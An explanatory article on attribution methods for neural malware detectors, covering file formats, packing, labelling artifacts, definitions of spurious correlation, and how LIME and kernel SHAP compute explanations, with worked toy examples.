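# Explaining neural malware classifiers with LIME and other attribution methods: learned concepts or dataset artifacts

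## What does a malware classifier see, and what is an explanation of its verdict?

Malware is software written to do harm, for instance to steal passwords or to encrypt a victim's files for ransom. A malware detector is a classifier that takes a file and outputs a score for how likely the file is to be malicious. For decades antivirus companies relied mainly on signatures, hand-written rules that each match a small family of known malicious files. Signatures rarely catch anything new, and VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through about 70 antivirus products, reported over 680,000 new samples a day, according to *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020). So companies and researchers turned to machine learning, and increasingly to neural networks, which learn their own rules from large collections of example files. Those rules are stored in thousands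 or millions of numerical weights that nobody can read directly. Attribution methods try to identify which parts of a file produced a given verdict. People use them to find out whether a detector has learned something about malicious software or only a dataset artifact, an accident of how its training files were collected.

### Static and dynamic detection

A dynamic detector runs the file in an isolated environment, usually a virtual machine, and records which system functions the program calls and which addresses it contacts. This record is close to what an analyst wants to know, but producing it takes a lot of computing resources, and some malware hides its behaviour when it detects a virtual machine. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) did not use dynamic analysis in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* for these reasons.

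A static detector examines a file without running it, so it can stop a malicious program before the program does anything, but it has to guess the program's behaviour from the file's contents. Anderson and Roth (2018) point out in *EMBER* that static malware detection is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can classify every possible file correctly. Every static detector therefore relies on statistical clues, some of which are much better than others.

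### Inside a Windows program

Windows programs come in the Portable Executable (PE) format. From front to back, a typical PE file looks like this:

| Part | What it holds |
|---|---|
| DOS header and stub | A tiny DOS program, there only for backward compatibility; the header ends with a pointer to the PE header |
| PE header | The type of machine the program is for, the number of sections, a timestamp |
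| Optional header | The address where execution starts, the linker version, the size of the code, pointers to tables such as the imports |
| Section table | The name, position and size of each section |
| Sections | Compiled code (usually in a section named .text), data, and resources such as icons and fonts |
| Slack bytes | Unused space between sections, which the compiler leaves because sections have to start at aligned positions |
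| Overlay | Anything appended after the last section |

The import table lists the functions that the program uses from Windows libraries, which hints at what the program can do. Much of the rest of the file is flexible, since Windows ignores section names and a programmer can rearrange most of the contents as long as the pointers still lead to the right places.

An attacker can also write nearly anything into the slack bytes or the overlay without changing what the program does. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the DOS header, the slack bytes and the overlay as places that should not affect a verdict. This is a bit strong for the overlay, because Aghakhani and colleagues built a tool that stores an entire encrypted program there.

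### Inside an Android app

An Android app is a package containing compiled code and a manifest that declares what the app needs from the phone. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) extracted eight sets of text strings from the manifest and code.

Four sets come from the manifest: the hardware the app asks for (camera, GPS), the permissions it requests (SEND_SMS, for example), the names of its components, and the intents it listens for. Intents are messages that Android passes between apps and components. An app that listens for BOOT_COMPLETED can start itself whenever the phone restarts, as malware often does.

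The other four come from the code. They are calls to system functions (API calls) that require a permission, the permissions the app actually uses, calls the team considered suspicious, such as getDeviceId(), and all network addresses. If an app calls a protected function without requesting the matching permission, it may contain an exploit that bypasses the permission system.

This procedure yielded about 545,000 different strings from 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones. Each app becomes a vector with one entry per string, which is one if the app contains the string and zero otherwise. The collection of apps, also named Drebin, became a common benchmark for Android malware detectors.

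### Features, bytes or pictures

Drebin's vector is a hand-built input, meaning that an expert decides in advance what to measure. EMBER, Anderson and Roth's dataset of 1.1 million PE files, also uses hand-built inputs. It describes each file with 2,351 numbers, including header fields, the size and entropy of its sections (entropy measures how random the bytes look), counts of each byte value, and the number of web addresses in its text. Its 2025 successor, EMBER2024, uses 2,568 numbers per file.

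There are far too many function names to give each its own position in these vectors, so a hash function assigns every imported function to one of 1,024 slots, and several functions can share a slot. This does little harm to detection, but an explanation that points to one slot may point to several unrelated functions.

Raff and colleagues wanted to avoid features designed by experts, partly because malware often violates the format's rules and is hard to parse. Their network, MalConv, takes up to about two million raw bytes of a file as input. A byte's numerical value means little by itself, since the same value may belong to an instruction, a letter or an icon. The network therefore first replaces each value with an embedding, a short list of learned numbers. Then 128 filters scan the file in windows of 500 bytes. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response, wherever in the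 file it occurred, and computes the score from these responses.

*Bytes to Threats* (2026), which follows the field from MalConv to newer transformer networks, still describes extreme input length as a major challenge for this approach. A common workaround is to truncate the file. The copy of MalConv that Perasso and colleagues examined reads the first megabyte, and a second network in their study reads only the first 100 kilobytes. Bytes past the cutoff cannot affect the score, so a faithful explanation cannot assign them any relevance, even if they are malicious.

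Other researchers draw the file as a grey-scale picture, with one pixel per byte, and train an image network on it. Malimg, a collection of such pictures from 25 malware families, is one example in the survey by Saqib, Mahdavifar and colleagues (2023), *A Comprehensive Analysis of Explainable AI for Malware Hunting*. An explanation is then an intuitive-looking heatmap over the picture. But the picture adds structure that the file doesn't have. Two pixels sit one above the other only because of where the rows break, and brightness treats byte values as quantities, which MalConv's embedding avoids.

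### Packing

Packing makes static detection harder with any of these inputs. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small routine that restores it in memory at run time. In the simplest case, the routine unpacks everything and then jumps to the original code. UPX, a popular packer of this kind, creates an empty section named UPX0 to reserve space and a section named UPX1 for the packed data. More elaborate packers unpack the program in layers, or only a fragment at a time, sometimes a single instruction. Packers also change the import table and section entropy, and some rewrite or delete the Rich header, a record of the build tools (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026, *Beyond the Wrapper*).

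*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) notes that common packers leave certain areas of the file untouched, and that classifiers can use those areas. Packing also does not always raise entropy. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) cites a large study in which many packers lowered it.

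Legitimate companies also pack their software, to protect intellectual property or prevent licence abuse. In three years of files from a security vendor's customers, Aghakhani and colleagues found packing in 75% of malicious samples and in up to 50% of benign ones. Packing alone is therefore weak evidence that a file is malicious.

### Where the labels come from

A classifier learns from files already labeled malicious or benign. Checking a million programs by hand is impractical, so dataset builders use the verdicts of the antivirus products on VirusTotal. For EMBER, Anderson and Roth labeled a file benign if no product flagged it and malicious if more than 40 did, which they said made the dataset relatively easy. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files in six formats and labeled a file malicious if at least five products without known business ties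 to each other flagged it. They labeled a file benign only if no product flagged it in a second scan at least 30 days after it first appeared.

They discarded the files in between. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, warn against removing uncertain cases from test data, because the test then no longer represents the real problem. EMBER2024 partly compensates with a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that every product missed at first. The benchmark models do much worse on these files.

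The bigger worry is that many antivirus products can mislabel the same file. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10, packed them with the commercial packer Themida, and uploaded them for scanning. More than ten products flagged each of 564 programs. A five-vote rule would probably label most of these harmless programs as malware in a dataset.

### Why false alarms dominate

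Researchers describe a detector's performance with two rates. The true positive rate is the share of malicious files that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags. Both depend on the threshold score above which the detector flags a file.

At a false positive rate of 1%, Anderson and Roth's feature-based model catches 98.2% of malware. In an office that receives 100 malicious files and 10,000 benign ones, it would catch about 98 of the malicious files and raise 100 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms would be wrong. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would still catch about 93 malicious files and raise only 10 false alarms. (MalConv caught slightly less malware on the same test files, 97.3% and 92.2% at the two rates.) The share of alarms that are false rises as malware gets rarer. Joyce and colleagues write that many detection tasks need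 a false positive rate below 0.1%, so a detector with 99% accuracy may raise too many false alarms to be usable.

### What counts as an explanation

For some detectors an explanation comes free with the score. Drebin's model is linear: it has one weight $w_s$ for each string $s$, and the score of an app is the sum of the weights of the strings it contains,

$$f(x) = \sum_{s \in x} w_s.$$

If the score exceeds a threshold, the classifier labels the app malicious. Suppose an app contains three strings, with invented weights of 0.9 for SEND_SMS, 0.4 for BOOT_COMPLETED and −0.2 for the camera. The weights add up to a score of 1.1 and show directly that SEND_SMS contributed the most to it. Drebin turns the strings with the largest weights into short sentences for the user.

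A neural network offers no such list, since the effect of one input depends on the others. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) instead defines an explanation for a single prediction $f_N(x) = y$, where $N$ is the network and $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$ is the input. The explanation is a vector $r = (r_1, \ldots, r_d)$ of relevance values, or attributions, in which $r_i$ gives the relevance of $x_i$ to the prediction. A positive value means that the feature counted towards the prediction, and a negative value means that it counted against it, so when the prediction is "benign", a positive value supports that verdict. Some heatmaps instead use the sign or colour to show the class, so that one colour always means malicious. It is worth checking which convention each heatmap uses before comparing two of them.

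The vector has as many entries as the input, so for a network that reads a megabyte of raw bytes it has about a million, too many for an analyst to go through. Warnecke and colleagues therefore ask that explanations in security be sparse, with the relevance concentrated on a few features.

The definition does not specify how to compute $r$. White-box methods use the network's internal weights. The simplest takes the gradient, $r_i = \partial y / \partial x_i$, which measures how much the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly. Black-box methods need only the outputs. They query the detector with many altered copies of the input and infer from the scores which features mattered. LIME does this by fitting a simple model to the scores. Black-box methods work on a commercial product whose network is secret, but the result is an approximation and can miss information that the weights contain.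 Developers can use either kind on their own network, though some white-box methods work only with particular architectures.

An attribution vector is also a local explanation. It explains one verdict on one file, and the detector may flag the next file for different reasons. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all files, for example that API calls generally matter more to it than header fields. Averaging many local explanations can produce a global one, but a feature that raises the malware score of half the files and lowers it for the other half may then seem irrelevant. Mohammed and Zhang instead used a tool named TRUSTEE to fit decision trees that imitate a neural detector over a whole dataset. Such a tree is a global surrogate, and fitting it requires only the detector's outputs.

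### Why a good test score doesn't settle the matter

Researchers normally train a model on part of their collection and measure its performance on the rest. A high score shows that whatever the model relies on also works for those files, but it doesn't show what that is.

Suppose all malicious files in a collection come from one source, all benign files come from another, and each source leaves some trace in its files. If the collection is split randomly into training and test sets, the traces appear in both, so a model that relies only on them can score as well as one that detects signs of harmful behaviour. Their scores would differ only on files from other sources.

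Something like this happened with public datasets, which at the time usually took their benign files from a clean installation of Windows plus some popular applications, and their malicious files from the online archive VirusShare. Raff and colleagues report that models trained on such data learned to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign". These models failed on files from an antivirus company, whereas models trained on the company's files worked on both collections.

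Testing a classifier on files from a second source can reveal a failure but may not show its cause. The Adobe Malware Classifier, a free tool from 2012, was trained on benign files that were mostly Windows programs. When Anderson and Roth ran it on EMBER's test set, it flagged 53% of the benign files as malware. This fits the suspicion that it separated Windows files from everything else, but they add that outdated training data could also explain the result.

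Splitting by date doesn't remove the problem either. EMBER2024 uses the first 52 weeks for training and the last 12 for testing, which keeps future information out of the training set, but both periods share one source and one labelling rule. If the antivirus products mistake packed harmless programs for malware in both periods, a detector that has merely learned to flag packing is scored as correct on those programs. *Dos and Don'ts*, by Arp and colleagues, recommends explanation methods alongside performance figures for this reason, because an attribution can point to the packing feature even when the test score is perfect.

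## When has a classifier learned a concept, and when a dataset artifact?

When an attribution points to packing, someone still has to decide whether a malware detector should use packing as a clue. Researchers disagree about such cases more than their shared vocabulary suggests. They often use "artifact", "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" interchangeably, but they apply different tests to decide what counts as one.

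### Shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many failures of neural networks under the name shortcut learning. They defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. As an example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions.

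Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. The training pictures gave no reason to prefer shape to position or size. People prefer shape because they know what the task is for, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

Security researchers have since taken over the term. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in encrypted network traffic, applies the word to models that rely on spurious correlations instead of meaningful features. This only moves the difficulty to the word "spurious". In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is a coincidence or if some outside variable produces it, and *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, starts from this definition. Most machine learning researchers don't. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations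 in Machine Learning*, went through 287 papers and found only 12 that defined the problem causally. In 126 papers the complaint was that a correlation would not generalise to new data, and in 104 that it was irrelevant to the task. Another 80 papers worried about harm, and 53 objected that a human wouldn't use the correlation. (Some papers made several of these complaints.)

### Three tests

By "harm", Bell and Wang mostly mean unfair treatment of groups of people, which matters little for malware. Three tests cover the other complaints.

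In the expert test, a malware analyst judges whether the feature is connected to malicious or harmless behaviour. The test covers both relevance and human-likeness, because the analyst's practice is the usual standard for relevance.

A feature passes the deployment test if its correlation with the label would survive among the files that the detector meets in use.

A feature passes the causal test if it helps make the program harmful rather than merely accompanying the harm. Bell and Wang describe a popular view on which a relationship is causal if changing one thing also changes the other. For programs, this can be tested fairly concretely by changing the feature, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the program can still do its damage.

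A correlation can fail the causal test but pass the deployment test. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon drives both, and neither affects the other. Yet a person could predict the tides reasonably well with a light meter for as long as the moon continues to drive both.

The deployment test also requires specifying where and when the classifier will be used, because no correlation holds across every possible collection of files. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely say where they expect their correlations to hold. A malware detector might be meant for next month's files on one company's laptops, or for everything people upload to VirusTotal, and the same feature could pass the test in one setting and fail it in the other.

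### Seven hard cases

The answers below are judgements, and some of them are arguable.

| Feature | Expert test | Deployment test | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to send text messages | Pass | Probably a pass | Pass, in apps that text premium numbers |
| Valid digital signature | Fail | Probably a pass | Fail |
| Packing | Experts differ | Weak pass | Fail |
| Deprecated Android permission | Usually a fail | Fail | Usually a fail |
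| File named by its own hash | Fail | Pass, where customers test the product | Fail |
| Compiler's byte pattern | Fail | Fail, once the mix of tools changes | Fail |
| "setup" in the file's path | Depends on the file | Depends on the file | Depends on the file |

The permission to send text messages, SEND_SMS, is the easiest case. Warnecke and colleagues found that it consistently received high relevance when a neural Android detector classified apps as malicious. This fits malware such as the FakeInstaller family, which needs the permission to take victims' money by secretly texting premium-rate services. Legitimate messaging apps need it too, so even here the feature is only one part of the harm.

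A digital signature shows who published a program and that nobody has altered it since signing. It places no limit on what the program does, and removing it leaves the code just as harmful or harmless. But software companies routinely sign their products, so a signature may predict harmlessness quite well in practice. Security companies already act on this. Kyadige, Rudd and Berlin (2019) write in *Learning from Context*, a study from the security company Sophos, that vendors never deploy learned detectors by themselves and back them with, among other things, lists of trusted signers.

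A list of trusted signers works because the product verifies the signature cryptographically. A detector based on byte patterns can usually detect only that a file contains something resembling a certificate, and an attacker can copy a certificate from another program. Kyadige and colleagues mention a similar trick, in which the attacker appends material from benign software to a malicious file. The correlation could therefore be reliable in ordinary use but fail as soon as attackers learned about it.

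Packing hides what a program does without changing it. Unpacked ransomware still encrypts files, although packing may be the reason it got past the antivirus product. Aghakhani and colleagues found that 75% of malicious files and up to 50% of benign ones were packed. At those rates, learning that a file is packed may multiply the odds that it is malicious by as little as 1.5. If one file in a hundred is malicious, that raises the probability from 1% to about 1.5%.

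*Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2022) gives GET_TASKS as an example of a deprecated permission and says it may be irrelevant to what an app does. That perhaps dismisses it too quickly, because a spying app could have used it to see which other apps were running. But GET_TASKS also reveals an app's age. A detector that has learned to treat old apps as malicious will miss new malware that doesn't request the permission and flag harmless old apps that do.

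Some customers of antivirus companies test a product by downloading a folder of known malware in which every file is named by its hash, a long number computed from the file's contents. The name has nothing to do with what the program does. Kyadige and colleagues concede that these files, which were on customers' machines, belonged to "the actual customer distribution, and not data pollution". They removed the files from their test data anyway, because a customer's experiment is not a threat. That seems right, but the argument for it depends on what the detector is for, and no statistic about the data could have settled it.

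The compiler pattern is the four letters QQSV, which Mohammed and Zhang found near the top of a detector's most important features. In machine code, the letters are the instructions push ecx, push ecx, push ebx and push esi, which save values for later. The files that contained them also had traces of Microsoft's build tools. Harmful and harmless programs both need to save values. The pattern indicated benign files in that dataset only because packing had hidden the malware's code, and unpacked malware from the same compiler could contain it too.

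Whether "setup" is a good clue depends on the rest of the file. Among the files that Kyadige and colleagues analysed, the word tended to raise the scores of malicious files and lower those of benign ones. This isn't necessarily a fault, since real installers often have "setup" in their names, and malware that poses as an installer uses the word so that people will run it.

### Four definitions of an artifact

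Work on malware mostly relies on some version of the expert test, but the versions give different results.

Perasso and colleagues use domain knowledge to decide in advance which parts of a file should matter. They rule out the DOS header, the slack bytes and the overlay, and expect the compiled code to matter most. This makes measurement easy, since nobody has to interpret any bytes. Mohammed and Zhang take the features that matter most to a trained detector and judge them by what they mean. They look at where each feature occurs and what surrounds it, and count how many packed and unpacked files of each class contain it. With the help of security experts, they then label each feature as behaviour or artifact.

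Both procedures reject certificates, which Mohammed and Zhang found in the overlay. They give different results for QQSV, which is in the code section. A network that relied on QQSV would score well on Perasso and colleagues' measure, but Mohammed and Zhang count QQSV as an artifact. Packed malware causes a similar problem. Because packed files often lack a normal code section, Perasso and colleagues use the first section marked as executable instead. That section may hold compressed data, so a network that merely reacted to the compression would be scored as if it were reading code.

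Mohammed and Zhang label sequences of instructions as behaviour because they reflect executable code, but one of these sequences is a jump, a move and two pushes. This does not seem to describe a program's behaviour any better than the four pushes of QQSV do. At this level of detail, the distinction between behaviour and artifact is partly a convention.

Warnecke and colleagues define an artifact as a feature that is unrelated to security but contributes strongly to predictions. In a PDF detector, they accept the number of JavaScript elements as meaningful because malicious documents often use JavaScript (88% of the malicious files in the dataset contained it, compared with 6% of the benign ones). They consider the number of US-letter-sized boxes an artifact. Under this definition, packing would probably count as related to security, and a compiler pattern would not.

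Warnecke and colleagues also reject three features that an Android detector used as signs of a benign app: the touchscreen, the permission to use the internet, and an entry that lets the user start the app from the launcher. Many malicious apps have these features too. But they add that benignity is difficult to define, which seriously limits the expert test. An analyst can list things that malware does, such as stealing contacts or sending paid texts. Harmless programs have little in common except that they don't do these things, and even the signature, which is about the best positive sign of harmlessness available, fails. Almost any feature that counts towards "benign" will therefore look like an artifact to an expert.

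In *Dos and Don'ts*, Arp and colleagues list spurious correlations among ten common pitfalls of machine learning in security. These arise when artifacts unrelated to the security problem "create shortcut patterns for separating classes". In their example, most of the attacks in a dataset come from one region of a network, and an intrusion detector learns to recognize that region's addresses instead of the attacks. Unlike the other definitions, theirs depends on the system's purpose, because a correlation that is spurious in one setting may be a valid signal in another. They therefore advise researchers to define the objective first and then check the learned correlations against it.

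By this standard, a hash used as a file name is a fine clue for a product that only has to find known malware, but an artifact for one that has to catch new threats. A signature is acceptable for estimating risk, but not for recognising what a program does. This is probably the most usable of the four definitions, although the researcher still has to do the hard part of stating the objective precisely enough to rule anything out.

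Six reviewers checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for the pitfalls, with two reviewers for each paper. They found spurious correlations fully present in 20% of the papers. Sampling bias, which often causes spurious correlations, was at least partly present in 90%. The 20% may well be too low, because the reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt and often couldn't tell what a model relied on if the paper made no attempt to explain the model's decisions.

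### Where artifacts come from

Arp and colleagues distinguish two general causes of dataset artifacts. In sampling bias, the collected files differ from the files in the world. In confounding, something correlated with the label also affects the features. Packing can involve both, since malware authors pack their files more often than other developers do, and a badly assembled dataset exaggerates the difference. Statistical methods can correct for sampling bias, but several require an estimate of how likely each file was to enter the collection, which security researchers rarely have.

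In malware datasets, artifacts have five main sources:

| Source | How the classes come apart | What a detector may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Collection period | Malware collections go stale after their release, while researchers download benign apps fresh | The age of an app |
| Collection source | Benign and malicious files come from different stores, archives or machines | Traces of origin, such as the address play.google.com |
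| Labelling | Antivirus verdicts decide which files count as malicious, and dataset builders discard the uncertain ones | The habits of antivirus products |
| Tools | The two classes went through different compilers, packers or signing tools | Instruction patterns, section names, certificate fields |
| Customers' tests | Customers download malware deliberately to try out a product | Hashes as file names, folders named "malware" |

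These sources can overlap. Most apps in AndroZoo, a large collection of Android apps, come from Google Play, but most of those flagged by at least ten antivirus products come from Chinese app markets. A researcher who uses that threshold to label malware therefore also introduces a difference in origin, even though all the apps come from one collection.

### From a relevant feature to a concept

The claim that a detector has learned a concept is stronger than the claim that a feature was relevant to its output. An attribution only identifies part of the input, and a person has to interpret what that part means.

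Warnecke and colleagues describe how this can mislead an analyst, using the example of VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code. One attribution highlighted the sizes of two buffers, 50 and 100 characters. The network never received these sizes, because a preparation step had replaced the numbers with placeholders such as INT0 and INT1. A human reader would naturally assume that the network had compared them, since writing too much data into too small a buffer is a classic flaw.

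Arp and colleagues seem to run into the same difficulty with the same network. They noticed that certain buffer sizes occurred almost only in safe code (115 of 116 cases for a size of 32). They then found the placeholders among the most relevant tokens and concluded that the network relied on combinations of artifacts. They may well be right. A simple linear model that looked only at short runs of tokens caught 96% of the flaws, while the network caught 82% at the same false positive rate, so the task apparently required little understanding of code. But the network can't have learned that a size of 32 is safe because, as Arp and colleagues point out, the placeholders hide the size.

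Even a correctly read explanation can suggest a broader concept than the network has learned. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard image networks classify as an elephant. Elephants do have that texture, so an expert who saw it highlighted in an ordinary photograph of one would not object. The networks' mistake is to identify elephants by texture alone.

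Something similar may be true of an Android detector that reads an app's raw instructions, which Warnecke and colleagues also studied. For the GoldDream malware family, the attributions highlighted a sequence of instructions in the function that intercepts text messages and phone calls and records them for an outside server. This passes the expert test and the causal test. But the sequence was identical in every member of the family, and a hand-written signature for GoldDream could match the same instructions. An attribution for a single GoldDream file therefore can't show that the network learned to recognise the interception of messages. Researchers would also need to find that its score rises for unrelated programs that intercept messages with different code, and stays low for harmless programs that happen to contain the same instructions.

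## How does LIME explain a malware verdict?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a black-box attribution method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* Even a very complicated model may behave simply around a single input, so LIME approximates it there with a simple model, fitted to the original model's scores on altered copies of that input. The simple model's weights are the explanation.

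Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on text and found a problem that also worries malware researchers, a classifier that relied on artifacts of its dataset. The classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it labeled 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy was only 57%.

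### The procedure

For an Android detector that reads text strings from an app, LIME would work like this:

1. Choose components that a person can read, such as the permissions that the app requests. They don't have to be the features that the detector uses. The app becomes a vector $x'$ of ones, because all of its components are present.
2. Switch some components off. LIME draws at random how many to change and which ones. Each draw gives a vector $z'$ of ones and zeros, which LIME translates back into an input $z$ that the detector accepts.
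3. Run the detector on every altered copy and record the score $f(z)$.
4. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original app.
5. Fit a linear model $g$ to the weighted scores, using only a few components.
6. Read the weights of $g$, which are the attributions.

In symbols, the explanation of the verdict on $x$ is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where $G$ is the set of linear models. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the detector near $x$:

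$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The proximity kernel $\pi_x$ weights each copy by its distance $D$ from the original, and $\sigma$ is the width of the kernel. When $\sigma$ is small, only copies that differ slightly from the original get much weight, while a very large $\sigma$ weights all copies about equally.

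The term $\Omega$ keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite if $g$ uses more than $K$ components, and zero otherwise. Solving the resulting problem exactly would take too long, so they first select $K$ components with Lasso, a regression method that pushes many weights to exactly zero. They then fit the weights of those components with ordinary least squares.

Running the detector takes most of the computing time. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a verdict from a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from a large image network took about ten minutes.

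"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses. The test used logistic regressions and decision trees trained on product reviews, each limited to at most ten words per review, so the correct words were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. This is encouraging, but the models were simple, and a review with a word deleted usually still looks like a review.

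### A detector small enough to check by hand

Consider an invented Android detector with three on/off features. SMS means that the app may send text messages, BOOT means that it starts itself when the phone restarts, and INTERNET means that it may go online. The score is

$$f = 0.1 + 0.2 \cdot \text{SMS} + 0.6 \cdot \text{SMS} \cdot \text{BOOT}.$$

INTERNET does not affect the detector's score, and BOOT affects it only when SMS is also present. This is reasonable, since an app that starts itself and sends texts is more suspicious than one that does either alone. The app to explain has all three features and scores 0.9.

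Only eight copies are possible, so LIME could query all of them. If the kernel is so wide that all eight count equally, the best linear fit gives SMS a weight of 0.5, BOOT 0.3 and INTERNET 0. If the kernel is so narrow that only the original and the three copies with a single feature switched off count, SMS gets 0.8, BOOT 0.6 and INTERNET 0.

| SMS | BOOT | Detector's score | Linear fit, equal weights | Linear fit, narrow kernel |
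|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| on | off | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| off | on | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| off | off | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.5 |

Both explanations are correct, but they measure different effects of SMS. The narrow kernel gives SMS a weight of 0.8 because removing it from this app would lower the score from 0.9 to 0.1. Equal weighting gives it 0.5, the average of that 0.8 and the 0.2 that SMS adds to an app without BOOT. The narrow fit matches the detector perfectly at the app and its nearest neighbours, but it predicts a score of −0.5 for an app with neither feature. Its weights add up to 1.4, more than the app's score, because it counts the joint contribution of 0.6 once for SMS and once for BOOT.

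The word "local" doesn't specify this choice, so an analyst who sees "BOOT: 0.3" or "BOOT: 0.6" next to a verdict can't tell what the number measures. Neither list shows that the two features work together, which is important for understanding this detector.

Limiting the explanation's length can hide even more. With $K = 1$ and equal weights, LIME would report only SMS, at 0.5. It would omit BOOT, even though switching BOOT off lowers the app's score from 0.9 to 0.3.

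The choice of kernel would not affect LIME's explanation of a linear detector such as Drebin's. The detector's score is a weighted sum of features, so a linear model can match it exactly at every copy, and LIME returns the same weights for any kernel (as long as $K$ is large enough). The kernel matters for neural networks because the effect of one feature can depend on which others are present.

### How wide should the neighbourhood be?

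LIME's software can weight the copies almost equally. Its separate version for tables of numbers divides each numerical feature into ranges and checks whether a copy falls in the same range as the original. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that this version's default kernel can be so wide that every copy gets a weight of nearly 1. When the kernel is very narrow, all of the coefficients go to zero. In between, a coefficient can change sign as the width changes, so the same feature can count for or against a verdict depending on a setting that most users never change. The paper recommends keeping the kernel wide.

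LIME works differently on text. By default, it deletes between one word and all of them, measures distance by the angle between $z'$ and the vector of ones, and uses a fairly narrow kernel, as Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) describe in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. In one restaurant review, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a kernel width of about 0.1 and in favour of it at widths above 0.2, which include the default of 0.25. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.

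An app described by strings resembles a document made of words, so the text version of LIME would be a natural choice. For the toy detector, a large sample drawn with these defaults gives SMS a weight of about 0.55, BOOT about 0.35 and INTERNET about −0.11. INTERNET gets a negative weight even though the detector doesn't use it. Every random copy has at least one feature switched off, so SMS and BOOT can both be on only if INTERNET is off. The linear model has no term for SMS and BOOT occurring together, so the absence of INTERNET partly stands in for that combination. The error for each string would be much smaller with hundreds of strings instead of three, but the example shows that a nonzero weight doesn't prove that the detector uses a feature.

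There is also some good news in the theory. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's weights settle down as the number of copies grows, and that for small decision trees the words that decide the outcome get large weights. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) show in *Explaining the Explainer* that for linear models the weights are proportional to the gradient, although badly chosen parameters can make LIME miss an important feature. The guarantee about settling down isn't much use in practice, though. The number of copies that it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of words, and at the default width it also contains a factor of about $10^{69}$. LIME surely needs far fewer copies than that, but the theorem doesn't tell anyone how many are enough for an app with several hundred strings. (How much repeated runs differ in practice is a matter of measurement.)

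Later researchers have changed almost every step of the procedure, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys the variants. Choosing a neighbourhood is still difficult. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) lists the kernel width, the distance measure and the way of altering inputs as sensitive parameters that users have to tune.

### Kernel SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) propose a way to choose the kernel without relying on intuition. They start from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the file's score minus the score of a baseline with every feature missing.

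To compute a Shapley value, add the features to the baseline one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much the score rises when the feature in question arrives. Equivalently, for $M$ features,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in the set $S$ are present. In the toy detector, take the baseline with everything off, which scores 0.1. If SMS arrives before BOOT, SMS adds 0.2 and BOOT adds 0.6. If BOOT arrives first, it adds nothing and SMS then adds 0.8. Each happens in half of the orders, so SMS gets 0.5 and BOOT gets 0.3. INTERNET never adds anything.

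Lundberg and Lee prove that LIME's regression produces exactly these values if it drops the penalty $\Omega$ and weights the copies by

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features that are on. This version of the regression is called kernel SHAP. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, which means that the linear model has to match the detector exactly at the file and at the baseline. The toy attributions therefore add up properly: 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.9. Equal weighting gave the same 0.5 and 0.3, but with a fitted score of 0.75. The two methods agree on the attributions only because the toy detector combines at most two features at a time. If a bonus required all three features, equal weighting would give each feature a quarter of it, and kernel SHAP would give each a third.

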